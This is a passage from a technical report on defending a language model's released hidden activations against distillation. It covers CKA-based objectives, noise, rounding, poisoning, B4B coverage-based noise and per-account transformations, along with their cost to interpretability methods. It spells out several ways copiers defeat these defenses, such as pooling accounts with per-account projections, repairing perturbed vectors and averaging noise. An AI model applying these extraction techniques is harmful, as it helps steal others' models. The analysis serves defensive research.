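This objective has an easy solution that protects nothing. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is at most 4, and it reaches 4 when they point in opposite directions. The model could therefore turn (2, 1) into (−2, −1) and reverse the signs in the final layer, whose rows would become (−3, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0). The logits would still be 6, 2 and 0. This wouldn't hinder a copier, because the projection it trains along with the student would have the opposite signs. The projection would compensate for any other rotation or rescaling in the same way.

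Separately trained networks already differ in much this way. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes experiments that used a single trained linear layer to join the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, which had the same architecture but different random starting weights. The joined network usually performed almost as well as the originals, and the worst joins still kept about 80% of the original accuracy. These results came from training the linear layer on the later network's task. Fitting it only to match the activations made accuracy collapse at several layers. That is somewhat reassuring for an owner, since a copier would fit its projection by matching activations. But the copier also trains the student's later layers, which can adapt to an imperfect match.

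The owner could try to rule out easy solutions with a measure that doesn't count rotations and rescalings as differences. A common choice is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $H$ and $A$ hold the activations of two models, with a row for each input and each column shifted to average zero. Then

$$\text{CKA}(H,A) = \frac{\|H^\top A\|_F^2}{\|H^\top H\|_F\,\|A^\top A\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. It still drops under other linear changes. If an activation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, stretching just one of them tenfold lowers the score from 1 to about 0.2. No information disappears. A naive student would suffer, because errors in the stretched coordinate would dominate its loss, but a copier can measure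 how much each direction varies and rescale it before training.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* includes a test much like this. The researchers inserted a linear layer into a trained classifier and trained that layer to lower the CKA score while keeping the answers right. The score dropped below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 when they matched separately trained networks of a similar type, and accuracy barely changed. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a study that started with two identical sets of activations and reduced the score almost to zero by moving a single input's activation in one set. The classes remained just as easy to separate. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a student would struggle.

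### The later layers still have to work

A better objective would reward the model only for differences that no projection can remove. But the protected model's later layers must still compute the right answer from the same vectors, so those vectors must contain the information behind the answer in a form the later layers can use.

This requirement is strictest at the final layer of a language model. Suppose the protected model gives the same next-token probabilities as its twin on every input. Let $U$ and $V$ be the two output matrices, after subtracting from each column its average over the vocabulary, which removes the constant that the softmax ignores. Then $Uh = Va$, and as long as $V$ doesn't erase any direction,

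$$a = (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top U\,h.$$

One fixed matrix turns every protected activation back into the twin's. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has numbers, so $V$ may erase few directions or none. In an image classifier with ten classes, activations can change much more without affecting the probabilities, which depend on at most nine directions. The result is exact only if the probabilities match exactly, so a defense that also changes the outputs would weaken it. The result also doesn't cover earlier layers, where the model can store information in forms that no linear map recovers.

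The closest experiment to such training is in Yunis's (2026) doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. Yunis wanted several networks to learn different things from the same data, so he trained them one after another and penalized the CKA score between each new network's middle layers and those of an earlier one. This is the twin objective with a better measure of distance.

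The image classifiers did learn different features. Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and fitted a linear probe to their combined activations to classify CIFAR-100 pictures. The probe reached 35.7% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. This is discouraging for a model's owner, because the new activations were, in combination, more useful for a task the networks hadn't trained on, and so would probably be more useful to a copier.

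Language models responded differently. When Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories, the penalty made their activations less similar. However, the gradients of the prediction loss stayed as similar between models as without the penalty, and Yunis concluded that the models had satisfied the penalty without really changing their predictions. On text from Simple English Wikipedia, the combined models did no better than ones trained without the penalty. Four variations on the penalty, including one that compared random projections of the activations, didn't help. Yunis suggests that a language model has less room to change because predicting text takes up much more of its capacity.

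Nobody tested whether a student could learn from these altered activations. If the models had only rewritten the same information in new coordinates, a projection would probably recover it. Yunis also considered that a model might move information between tokens. A projection that handles one token at a time couldn't undo that, so a copier would need a regressor that reads several positions at once.

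### Could activations be hard for a small student to imitate?

The need for correct answers rules out activations that lack the relevant information. It doesn't rule out activations that are expensive to reproduce. An owner could borrow the proxy student from the output defenses and train the model to make the proxy fail:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \mu\,\min_{\theta,\,W}\;\mathbb{E}\left\| \frac{h}{\|h\|} - \frac{W s_\theta}{\|W s_\theta\|} \right\|^2,$$

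where $s_\theta$ is the proxy's activation and $W$ its projection. The inner minimum means that the proxy keeps learning during training, so the model gets no credit for a rotation that the proxy can soon match. It also makes the training expensive, because the owner has to train the proxy alongside the model.

The model could most easily lower this loss by putting complicated values in directions that its later layers don't use. A small student would waste capacity trying to match those values. A copier could counter this by finding which directions help predict the next token on ordinary text and giving the others little weight.

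A subtler scheme would hide the useful information itself. Suppose the twin stores a number $b$, which is $+1$ when a statement is true and $-1$ when it is false. The protected model could instead store two numbers, $r$ and $rb$, where $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to a complicated property of the input unrelated to whether the statement is true. The next layer multiplies them and gets $b$, since $r^2 = 1$. If $r$ is equally often positive and negative whatever the value of $b$, no linear map can recover $b$ from the pair. A student that imitates the activation must learn to compute $r$, which does not improve its answers.

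This would probably slow a copier rather than stop it. A small nonlinear network can decode anything the teacher's next layer can, so the copier could train one on the vectors it has collected and then distill from the result. Finding the right pairs among thousands of coordinates could be difficult, but the copier might have millions of examples. The same scheme would also defeat a linear probe for $b$, so it would hinder the researchers the owner exposed the activations for.

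No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a language model's hidden layers to mislead student models. Style steering and Yunis's penalty come closest, but neither study trained a student on the altered activations. Disguising activations would also take up capacity the model could otherwise use for its tasks, and nobody has measured how much this would reduce its performance.

### Distorting the model or only the copy

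Every objective above changes the model itself, so the same vectors have to mislead a student and also produce correct answers for customers. An owner can instead compute answers from the true activations and alter only the copy it sends to outsiders. In the small example, the customer's answer would still come from (2, 1), while a researcher might receive (−1, 2) or a version with added noise.

Because no later layer uses the exposed copy, the owner can distort it freely without changing any of the model's answers. However, a copier's projection would still compensate for any fixed rotation. The owner also doesn't need to retrain anything and could send different copies to different accounts.

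The two approaches also differ for researchers. If the owner distorts the model itself, its activations may be hard to read, but they still produce its answers, so findings about them apply to the deployed system. If the owner distorts only the released copy of the activations, a probe might miss something the model uses or detect something the distortion introduced. Antidistillation sampling also leaves the model unchanged and alters only its output, but customers need correct, readable text, which limits how much the owner can alter it. Customers don't need activations, so only the researchers who asked for the copy would object if it were badly distorted.

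## Can the released vectors themselves be made hard to learn from?

Altered activations have to stop someone from copying the model while remaining useful to everyone else. No test on a language model's inner layers is available, so the closest evidence comes from embedding services. These services run a model called an encoder, which returns vectors from its last layers for a customer's image or text. Customers use the vectors in their own small classifiers or search tools.

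### What embedding services share with exposed activations

Copying an encoder can take little money or computation. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) sent ordinary photographs to image encoders and trained student models to return the same vectors. Copying an encoder sold by Clarifai took 5,000 queries and cost $16, and classifiers built on the copy kept at least 95% of the accuracy of those built on the original. Copying OpenAI's CLIP encoder took 54 hours on one GPU, compared with about 256,000 GPU-hours to train it, and classifiers built on the copy kept at least 93% of the accuracy.

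The service gave the copier a moderate advantage in the test that measured it. A student trained on 2,500 photographs without the service reached 71.4% on a traffic-sign test, and one trained with the service's vectors for the same number of photographs reached 79.2%.

Copying a model from its vectors also works better than copying it from its labels. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, copied an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 from its vectors, then copied a classifier built on the same encoder from its labels. The copy made from vectors scored 75.5% on CIFAR-10, and the copy made from labels scored 66.9%. On photographs of house numbers, the scores were 69.6% and 38.1%. *Can't Steal?* (2022) reports the same pattern and attributes it to the richer information in the vectors. For text, *Embedding Inference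 Attack* (2026) describes a 2025 study that distilled commercial embedding services into small local models using only the vectors the services returned.

Much of this should carry over to a language model's activations, because results about noise and changes of coordinates depend mainly on features the two settings share. In both, the owner returns a long vector for an input the outsider chooses, the copier trains a student to match the vector, and honest users want to run simple linear tools on it.

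Copying an encoder is a different goal from copying a language model. A student that reproduces an encoder's vectors has copied everything the service sells. Someone copying a language model wants a student that writes good text, and activations from a middle layer are only an extra training signal for that. Guigon and colleagues found almost no gain from them once the student had the logits. Accuracy figures from encoders therefore probably exaggerate what a language model's copier would gain from clean vectors. Copiers of leading language models also usually have a smaller network than the original, whereas the copy was larger in most of the tests by Liu and colleagues, and it did worse when it was a less capable network.

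An image encoder returns one vector per query, but a language model could return one for every token. A 4,000-token prompt would then yield as many vectors from one layer as an image encoder returns for 4,000 photographs. Defenses that rely on the copier having few vectors should therefore be weaker for language models.

### Why noise mostly costs the copier more queries

Suppose the owner adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the activation $h$ before releasing it, draws the noise afresh for every query, and makes it zero on average. The copier trains a student whose projected activation on the input $x$ is $g(x)$. The student's average squared error against the noisy vectors is

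$$\mathbb{E}\|h+\varepsilon-g(x)\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|h-g(x)\|^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\langle \varepsilon,\;h-g(x)\rangle+\mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\|^2.$$

The middle term is zero because the noise averages zero for every input, and the last term is the same for every student. The student with the smallest error on the noisy vectors therefore also has the smallest error on the clean ones. For example, suppose one coordinate has a true value of 2 and the noise adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. A student that predicts $p$ has an average squared error of $\frac12(3-p)^2+\frac12(1-p)^2=(p-2)^2+1$, which is lowest at $p=2$.

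Noise hurts a copier that has few vectors. Suppose the student's activation has 640 numbers and the copier fits the projection by least squares on $n$ tokens. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ then adds $640\,\sigma^2/n$, on average, to the squared error of each predicted coordinate. With a million tokens (a thousand prompts of 1,000 tokens each), that is less than 0.1% of the noise's variance. The student's own layers have far more weights to learn, so the added error would be larger in practice, but it would still be proportional to $\sigma^2/n$. Doubling $\sigma$ therefore means the copier needs about four times as many vectors for the same precision.

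The derivation is exact only for squared error. The activation loss given earlier first rescales each vector to length 1, which shrinks the part of a noisy vector that comes from $h$. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, this doesn't change the direction of the average target, and the copier can skip the rescaling anyway.

Averaging helps an honest user less than it helps someone distilling the model. A classifier fitted on many noisy vectors can average out the noise during training, but it still takes one noisy vector as input for each later prediction. A distilled student computes its own vectors, which have no noise.

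Dziedzic and colleagues tested noise as a defense for an image encoder against a copier that made 9,000 queries and did not try to counter the noise. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a user's classifier and for a copy.

| Standard deviation of the noise | User, average 0 | Copy, average 0 | User, average 10 | Copy, average 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 66.7 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
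| 1 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| 2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 56.8 |
| 3 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 56.9 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 55.8 |

Noise with a mean of zero had little effect on either the copy or the user. Noise with a mean of 10 lowered the copy's score by about 10 points, but almost all of that loss appeared at the smallest standard deviation, so the constant offset probably caused it. The copier can easily remove a constant offset by subtracting the average of all the vectors it has received, or by adding a learned constant for each coordinate to its projection.

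### Noise tied to the input

If the noise is drawn fresh for each query, a copier can average it out by sending the same prompt many times. The owner can prevent this by making the noise a fixed function of the input, so that every repeat returns the same noisy vector. One way to do this is with a keyed hash like the one Ngo and Chattopadhyay used to pick writing styles.

This prevents a copier from averaging out the noise by repeating a query, but the derivation still almost entirely holds. The noise still averages zero across different inputs, and a student can reproduce it only by memorizing individual inputs. The copier is now limited by the number of different prompts instead of the number of queries. That limit matters when the copier needs good questions with checkable answers, as in the tests by Libon and colleagues, but a copier that only wants the model's activations on existing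 text can use any web page as a prompt.

A language model reads from left to right, so a token's activation depends only on the text up to that token. If the owner derives the noise from the whole prompt, the copier can attach different endings to the same passage and get new noise on identical activations. To prevent this, the owner would have to derive each token's noise only from the text up to that token. Even then, changing one distant word would produce new noise while barely changing the activation.

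The owner could look for such near-duplicates. Dziedzic and colleagues tried this on images, comparing each new vector with earlier ones from the same account and replacing close matches with strong random noise. The defense lowered the accuracy of a copier who sends two altered versions of every photograph from 53.1% to 41.2%, while a user lost 1.5 points. But at one typical setting the detector flagged about 16% of unrelated pairs and missed 21% of true matches. Copiers can also avoid sending near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues sent each photograph once, altered it many times on their own computer, and trained the student to return the original's vector for every version. The student scored 79.2% with 2,500 queries, and 79.1% when they used 252,500 queries to get a separate vector for each version.

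### Truncation, rounding and poisoning

Changes that depend on the input can bias what the student learns. Liu and colleagues tested three such changes. One keeps only the largest values in each vector and sets the rest to zero, and another rounds every value. The third, poisoning, moves each vector up to a fixed distance in the direction that would most increase a student's training loss. The owner finds that direction by training a proxy student. In these tests the proxy used exactly the copier's settings, which favors the defense.

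Users trained and tested their classifiers on the altered vectors. The copier trained its student on them, then built classifiers on the student's output. The table gives percent accuracy on traffic signs for two of the study's three encoders, which were trained on the image sets STL-10 and CIFAR-10 and produce vectors of 512 values.

| Change | User, STL-10 | Copy, STL-10 | User, CIFAR-10 | Copy, CIFAR-10 |
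|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 74.6 | 80.7 | 79.4 |
| Keep the 100 largest values | 72.9 | 74.9 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Keep the 10 largest values | 48.7 | 63.4 | 56.6 | 61.4 |
| Round to one decimal place | 66.3 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| Poison, moving the vector by at most 3 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 82.4 | 71.1 |
| Poison, moving the vector by at most 10 | 48.3 | 53.4 | 66.9 | 57.6 |
| Poison, moving each value by at most 0.05 | 60.3 | 56.7 | 70.8 | 56.5 |

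Truncating or rounding the vectors hurts the user more than the copier. With vectors rounded to one decimal place, the copy of the STL-10 encoder was almost 9 points more accurate than the service it was copied from. The copy seems to smooth out the rounding errors because it fits one function to thousands of vectors, while the user has to work with each rounded vector individually.

Poisoning was the only change that sometimes hurt the copier more than it hurt users. It worked best on the CIFAR-10 encoder with a limit of 3, where the copy lost about 8 points of accuracy and users lost none. But at the same setting, the copy of the STL-10 encoder lost less than 1 point, and stronger poisoning sharply lowered users' accuracy on both encoders. Liu and colleagues concluded that all three defenses were insufficient.

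Even when altered vectors hurt a student, the copier may be able to repair them. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that identifies which of these defenses a service uses and estimates the clean vectors before training. For copies of encoders tested on CIFAR-10, made with the copying method of Liu and colleagues, repair raised accuracy from 63.6% to 76.1% under truncation, from 64.6% to 77.2% under rounding and from 62.3% to 78.6% under noise. An attack prepared only for truncation and rounding still raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points under noise. The largest gain in any test was 24.6 points.

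The results in *BESA* don't include an undefended service, so they don't show how much of the loss the repair made up. The unrepaired copies may also have been weak, since rounding had barely affected copies in the earlier tests. The attack requires the copier to be able to imitate the defense on its own encoders, and an owner could exploit that requirement.

### Defenses borrowed from classifiers

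Dziedzic and colleagues also asked whether five existing defenses for classifiers could protect encoders. They found that each relied on something an encoder doesn't have.

Prediction poisoning, the classifier version of the poisoning above, tries to change outputs in a way that misleads the copier's student but leaves users' results alone. To do the same, an encoder's owner would need stand-ins for both the copier's student and every customer's classifier, but it doesn't know what customers want to classify. Detecting suspicious queries requires knowing what normal ones look like, and customers may legitimately send an encoder almost anything. Proof-of-work defenses make the user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read each answer, and the puzzle gets harder as the user's queries reveal more about the model. These defenses use class probabilities to measure how much a query reveals,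 and an encoder doesn't produce them.

The other two defenses try to prove theft after it happens. Dziedzic and colleagues watermarked an encoder by training it to also record in its vectors whether a picture had been rotated by more or less than 180 degrees. Predictions of the rotation from a stolen copy's vectors were usually right 55% to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for an unrelated encoder. A statistical test over many pictures can detect that difference. However, an owner must retrain its encoder to add the watermark, and an ordinary encoder might happen to record the same property.

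Dataset inference can detect copying because a model behaves slightly differently on its own training data, and a copy inherits the difference. The signal is weak in encoders, so *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) measures it over many training images at once by modeling how the vectors are distributed. The method identified copies even after the copier shuffled the values in its vectors or applied a linear transformation to them. An arbitrator needs the owner's private training data and access to the suspect model, which a foreign competitor could easily refuse to give. The copier also already has the capability by the time the test is run.

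### Noise that grows with what an account has seen

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) aims to act during copying while sparing ordinary users. It assumes that a user with one task, such as sorting pictures of clothes, receives vectors from a small region of the space, while a copier needs vectors from all over it. B4B measures how much of the space each account has seen and adds more noise to the vectors it returns as that share grows.

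To measure coverage, the owner divides the space into regions called buckets with locality-sensitive hashing, which usually puts nearby vectors in the same bucket. In a common version, the owner draws random directions and records whether each vector points along or against each one. With the directions (1, −1) and (1, 2), the vectors (2, 1) and (1.9, 1.2) point along both directions, so they share a bucket. The vector (−1, 2) points against the first and along the second, so it is in a different bucket. Twelve directions give $2^{12}$, or 4,096, buckets. An account's coverage $c$ is the fraction of buckets that contain at least one of its vectors.

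The number of buckets needs tuning. With 256, varied photographs from ImageNet filled all of them after about 50,000 queries. With 16,384, no dataset filled more than 40%. With 4,096, ImageNet photographs filled about 80% after 100,000 queries, while queries from three ordinary classification tasks filled less than 30% after 50,000.

The standard deviation of the noise is

$$\sigma(c)=\lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,c/\beta}-1\right).$$

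The owner chooses the noise level $\alpha$ that an account gets when its coverage reaches $\beta$, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the noise low before then. Suppose the owner wants noise of 5 at 90% coverage and sets $\lambda$ to one millionth. Then $\ln(\alpha/\lambda)$ is $\ln(5{,}000{,}000)$, or about 15.4. At 90% coverage, the exponential is 5 million and the noise is 5. At 45%, the exponent is half as large, so the exponential is the square root of 5 million, about 2,236, and the noise is only about 0.002. The noise grows about tenfold with each further 13 points of coverage.

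This could work better than constant noise because, as derived earlier, the number of vectors needed to average out strong noise grows with its variance. Increasing the noise's standard deviation tenfold means the copier needs about a hundred times as many vectors. The copier can still learn from such vectors in principle, but in practice it could not obtain enough of them.

For most of their tests, Dubiński and colleagues set the noise to reach 1 at 80% coverage. They protected SimSiam, an image encoder trained on ImageNet that returns 2,048 values, and used a secret transformation for each account. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

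| Who queries | No defense | With B4B |
|---|---|---|
| User with one task | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| Copier, one account, 50,000 ImageNet photographs | 65.2 | 35.7 |
| Copier, one account, 100,000 ImageNet photographs | 68.1 | 12.0 |
| Copier, one account, 100,000 web images | 64.9 | 41.0 |
| Copier, two accounts with 50,000 queries each | not tested | 39.6 |
| Copier, four accounts with 25,000 each | not tested | 34.0 |
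| Copier, six accounts with about 16,700 each | not tested | 26.6 |

Users lost almost no accuracy under B4B. Constant noise didn't protect the encoder without hurting users. At a standard deviation of 10, it lowered the copy's accuracy to 36.3% but also lowered the user's to 65.1%, and at 0.1 it affected neither. B4B also worked on a second encoder, DINO, where it reduced the accuracy of a copy made with 50,000 queries from 67.9% to 42.0% and the user's by 0.3 points.

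The 12.0% exaggerates the effect of the defense. The copier that sent 100,000 queries did worse than the one that sent 50,000 because the later vectors were noisy enough to spoil the student's training. It could have discarded those vectors and kept the 35.7%, or given noisier vectors less weight. If the noise is fresh each time, it could have found the current noise level by sending the same prompt twice. These copiers were also fairly weak without the defense, scoring far below the encoder's own 90.4%. Dziedzic and colleagues had reached 80.0% with 250,000 queries to an undefended encoder of the same kind.

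The defense's assumption that copiers see more of the space than honest users is weak for language models. Someone copying only a model's skill at competition mathematics would send narrow prompts and look like an ordinary customer. A researcher training a sparse autoencoder needs activations on varied text, so the defense could easily flag that researcher as a copier. The thresholds would also need retuning, because 25 prompts of 4,000 tokens return as many vectors from one layer as 100,000 photographs.

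### A different coordinate system for each account

A copier can keep each account's coverage low by spreading queries over many accounts. Per-user transformations are meant to make the vectors from different accounts hard to combine. The owner picks a secret random transformation for each account and applies it to every vector the account receives. Dubiński and colleagues tried affine transformations (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant vector), shuffling the order of the values, inserting constants, and converting each vector into a string of zeros and ones.

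Affine transformations barely affect a user's linear classifier, because training can find new weights that cancel the change. On CIFAR-10, accuracy went from 90.4% to 90.2%. Shuffling the values and padding the vectors with constants changed accuracy by 0.01 points. The binary version lowered accuracy more, from 90.4% to 88.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 68.4% on house numbers. With the DINO encoder, it lowered accuracy on house numbers from 70.7% to 59.5%.

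The property that spares users also helps copiers. Suppose account 1 receives $y_1=Ah+a$ and account 2 receives $y_2=Bh+b$ for the same activation $h$. If $A$ is invertible, then

$$y_2 = BA^{-1}(y_1-a)+b,$$

so a single affine map converts one account's vectors into the other's. A copier can fit that map by sending the same inputs through both accounts. For vectors with 2,048 values, 2,049 shared inputs determine it exactly if there is no noise and no input is redundant. With a language model, a few prompts could supply that many tokens.

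Dubiński and colleagues tested this approach with 10,000 shared queries for each account and a trained linear map. Two accounts did slightly better than one, but more accounts did worse, partly because the test fixed the total at 100,000 queries. Each added account spent 10,000 of them on alignment, so six accounts collected vectors for only about 50,000 different photographs, and ten accounts would have had no queries left for copying. An undefended copier with 50,000 photographs had reached 65.2%, so most of the six accounts' loss came from noise and errors in the fitted maps.

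A real copier wouldn't have to keep the total fixed. At the scale of the campaigns Anthropic described, a few thousand tokens of alignment per account would be a small expense. Tightening the noise settings didn't help much against pooled accounts either. With a much stricter limit on coverage, a single copier's score with 50,000 queries fell from 35.7% to 20.0%, but four pooled accounts still reached 33.2%, nearly the same as before.

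A copier may not even need to align the accounts. It can train one student but give each account $u$ its own projection $W_u$ and constant $c_u$, and minimize

$$\sum_u \mathbb{E}\left\|\,y_u - W_u\,s_\theta(x) - c_u\right\|^2,$$

where $s_\theta(x)$ is the student's activation on the input. Each projection absorbs that account's affine transformation, and the student learns from all of them. No input has to pass through two accounts, so the owner can't catch the copier by looking for shared prompts. Each account only has to send enough tokens to fit its own projection, at least 641 for a student with 640 values per token and probably several thousand in practice. Dubiński and colleagues assumed that the copier would convert every account's vectors into one space first, so their results don't cover this method.

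Binary vectors would resist alignment better because they discard information that no projection can recover. In the alignment tests, they were the hardest to convert between accounts, even with 10,000 shared queries. Users lose some accuracy with them, and anyone who wanted to study the original activations would lose much more.

*I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that gets past B4B's coverage estimate, noise and transformations, and produces a copy that performs almost as well as the original encoder.

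## What would interpretability researchers lose?

The honest users in the embedding tests were customers who trained small classifiers on the vectors they received. Interpretability researchers need more than that. Some of their methods need accurate individual readings, and others need activations from very broad text, a stable coordinate system, or permission to write changed activations back into the running model. A defense can therefore ruin some methods without affecting others.

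Linear probes and sparse autoencoders only read activations. In patching, a researcher also writes them, copying an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation instead of replacing the whole vector. Circuit tracing follows how features in early layers produce features in later ones. Researchers also compare models to find what changed, for example between two versions of the same model.

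| Method | Main need | Noise | Rounding | Secret rotation for each account | Training that alters hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Accurate single readings | More misread tokens | Little loss at fine steps | No loss within one account | Old probes may fail, and new ones may too if the owner hides the property |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations from broad text | False features crowd out weak real ones | Weak features probably go first | No loss within one account, but shared dictionaries fail | Old dictionaries fit less well |
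| Patching and steering | Write access | Serious for patching, mild for steering | Little loss at fine steps | No loss if the owner reverses it on entry | Tests the altered model |
| Circuit tracing | All layers in one coordinate system, plus attention patterns and weights | Connections look weaker than they are | Little loss at fine steps | Fails if each layer has its own rotation | Traces the altered circuits |
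| Comparison across models | The same coordinates for both models | Hides small changes | Hides small changes | Direct comparison fails if the rotation differs | Mixes the defense with real changes |

Most of these entries rest on argument rather than experiments. Researchers have measured how the small rounding errors of ordinary computing affect probes, and how autoencoder features change when a model's weights are stored at lower precision. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested any of the five methods on activations deliberately distorted to prevent distillation.

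### Probes and the accuracy of one reading

Suppose a probe separates true statements from false ones. Along the probe's direction, the two class averages are 2 units apart, and the tokens in each class have a standard deviation of 0.5 around their average. The best threshold is halfway between the averages, 1 unit from each. If the tokens in each class are normally distributed, the probe misclassifies the 2.3% that lie more than two standard deviations from their average toward the other class.

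Now the owner adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and the researcher averages $n$ readings of the same token, each with fresh noise. The share of misread tokens becomes

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.5^2+\sigma^2/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. With $\sigma=1$ and a single reading, the probe misreads 18.6% of tokens. Averaging 16 readings brings this down to 3.7%, but it takes 16 times as many queries.

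Averaging works only if the noise changes between readings. If the owner ties the noise to the input, the researcher stays at 18.6% however many times they repeat a reading, while a copier can still average over different inputs. This version of the defense therefore probably hurts probing more than it hurts distillation.

Researchers can reduce this loss in two ways. A probe for a property of a whole answer can average over the answer's tokens if each token has separate noise. With 100 tokens, the error would be 2.5% even if none of the natural scatter averaged out. The researcher can also learn the probe's direction from many noisy tokens and give it to the model's owner, who can run the probe on the true activations, returning the error to about 2.3%. The researcher would then have to trust the owner's report.

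Rounding does less damage. Rounding each coordinate to a multiple of $\delta$ adds an error with a standard deviation of about $\delta/\sqrt{12}$. If the probe draws on many coordinates and their errors are independent, rounding to one decimal place leaves the misread share at 2.3%, and rounding to whole numbers raises it to only 4.2%. These estimates fail when most coordinates are smaller than half a step, because rounding then sets them to zero. Liu and colleagues found that rounding encoder vectors to one decimal place lowered users' accuracy by 8 or 9 points.

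*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) has the best measurement of how numerical error affects probes. A GPU gives slightly different activations for the same text depending on the number format and how many requests it processes together. Khatri trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, then tested each probe under settings other than the one it was trained on. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, their accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and 0.076% of individual predictions changed.

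These errors were far smaller than the changes any useful defense would make. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the number of simultaneous requests moved an activation by about 1% of its length. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates has a total length of about 64, which would be 64% of an activation of length 100. Khatri's result shows that an owner could release activations in 16-bit precision with almost no harm to probes, but this would hardly slow someone copying the model. Clustering and other methods that depend on which activations are closest together would be somewhat more fragile, since the lists of nearest neighbors also shifted slightly.

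Probes can also work on quantized models, whose weights are stored with fewer bits. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes detected hallucinations with at least 80% accuracy on every natural-language benchmark it covers, in three quantized models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Autoencoders run thousands of detectors at once

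Noise should hurt a sparse autoencoder more than a probe because the autoencoder checks for tens of thousands of features on every token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, includes dictionaries of about 64,000 features for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. These autoencoders keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features on each token. If each feature instead turned on whenever its reading passed a threshold of two standard deviations of the noise, noise alone would turn on about 2.3% of the absent features, or nearly 1,500 per token. A threshold of four standard deviations would reduce that to about two. Keeping only the 50 strongest features would limit the total, but false features would push out weak real ones.

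More data would help the researcher less than it helps a copier, because the copier's student takes clean text as input, while an autoencoder must infer which features are present from a single noisy vector. If the owner draws fresh noise each time, the researcher could use one reading of a vector as the input and another reading of the same vector as the target. Training would then no longer reward the autoencoder for reproducing noise, but the false detections would remain because the input would still be noisy.

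No direct measurement of this loss exists, but *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) reports a related one, the loss caused by quantization. Duan ran the same text through Gemma-2-2B at full precision and with its weights rounded to fewer bits, then read both sets of activations with the same sparse autoencoder. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its values in the two runs had a correlation above 0.9. Of the active features, 99.1% survived at 8 bits, 81.3% at 7 bits, 51.3% at 6 bits and 12.4% at 4 bits. Weak features were lost first. At 6 bits, 5% of the quarter with the lowest peak values survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest.

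That pattern fits the argument about noise, but the percentages don't apply to rounding the released vectors. Coarser weights change the computation in every layer, so errors can build up before the activations reach the autoencoder. Rounding only the exported copy adds one error at the end.

### Why a researcher looks like a copier

An autoencoder can learn a feature only if the feature appears in its training data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) gives the probability that a collection of $U$ activations misses a feature as $(1-p)^U$, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is active and the tokens are assumed to be independent. For a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens, this probability is 90% with one million activations and 2% with 40 million. Training on the same activations again can't teach the autoencoder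 a feature that is missing from them.

Koriagin and colleagues found that reuse works well once the collection is large enough. For one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a dictionary of 16,000 features needed 20 to 40 million different activations, and one of 128,000 needed 160 to 320 million. Public projects have used far more. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 2 models, used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each of more than 400 autoencoders. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained its autoencoders on 90% of a 10-billion-token sample of educational web text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained a related tool for circuit tracing on 10 billion tokens. At the low end, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared stages of a model's training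 with about 400 million tokens. The table converts these figures into prompts of 4,000 tokens.

| Project | Tokens | Prompts of 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Koriagin and colleagues, smallest sufficient collections | 20 to 320 million | 5,000 to 80,000 |
| *Crosscoding Through Time* | About 400 million | About 100,000 |
| He and colleagues | 9 billion | 2.25 million |
| *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* | 10 billion | 2.5 million |
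| *Gemma Scope*, each autoencoder | 4 to 16 billion | 1 to 4 million |

The campaigns that Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account. A researcher who needs 80,000 prompts and sends them from one account would send about 120 times that average. The training data in He et al., at billions of tokens over millions of prompts, would be on the scale that the US agencies described. A vector of 4,096 numbers in 16-bit precision takes 8 kilobytes, so downloading one layer's activations would also mean transferring about 2.6 terabytes for 320 million tokens and 74 terabytes for 9 billion.

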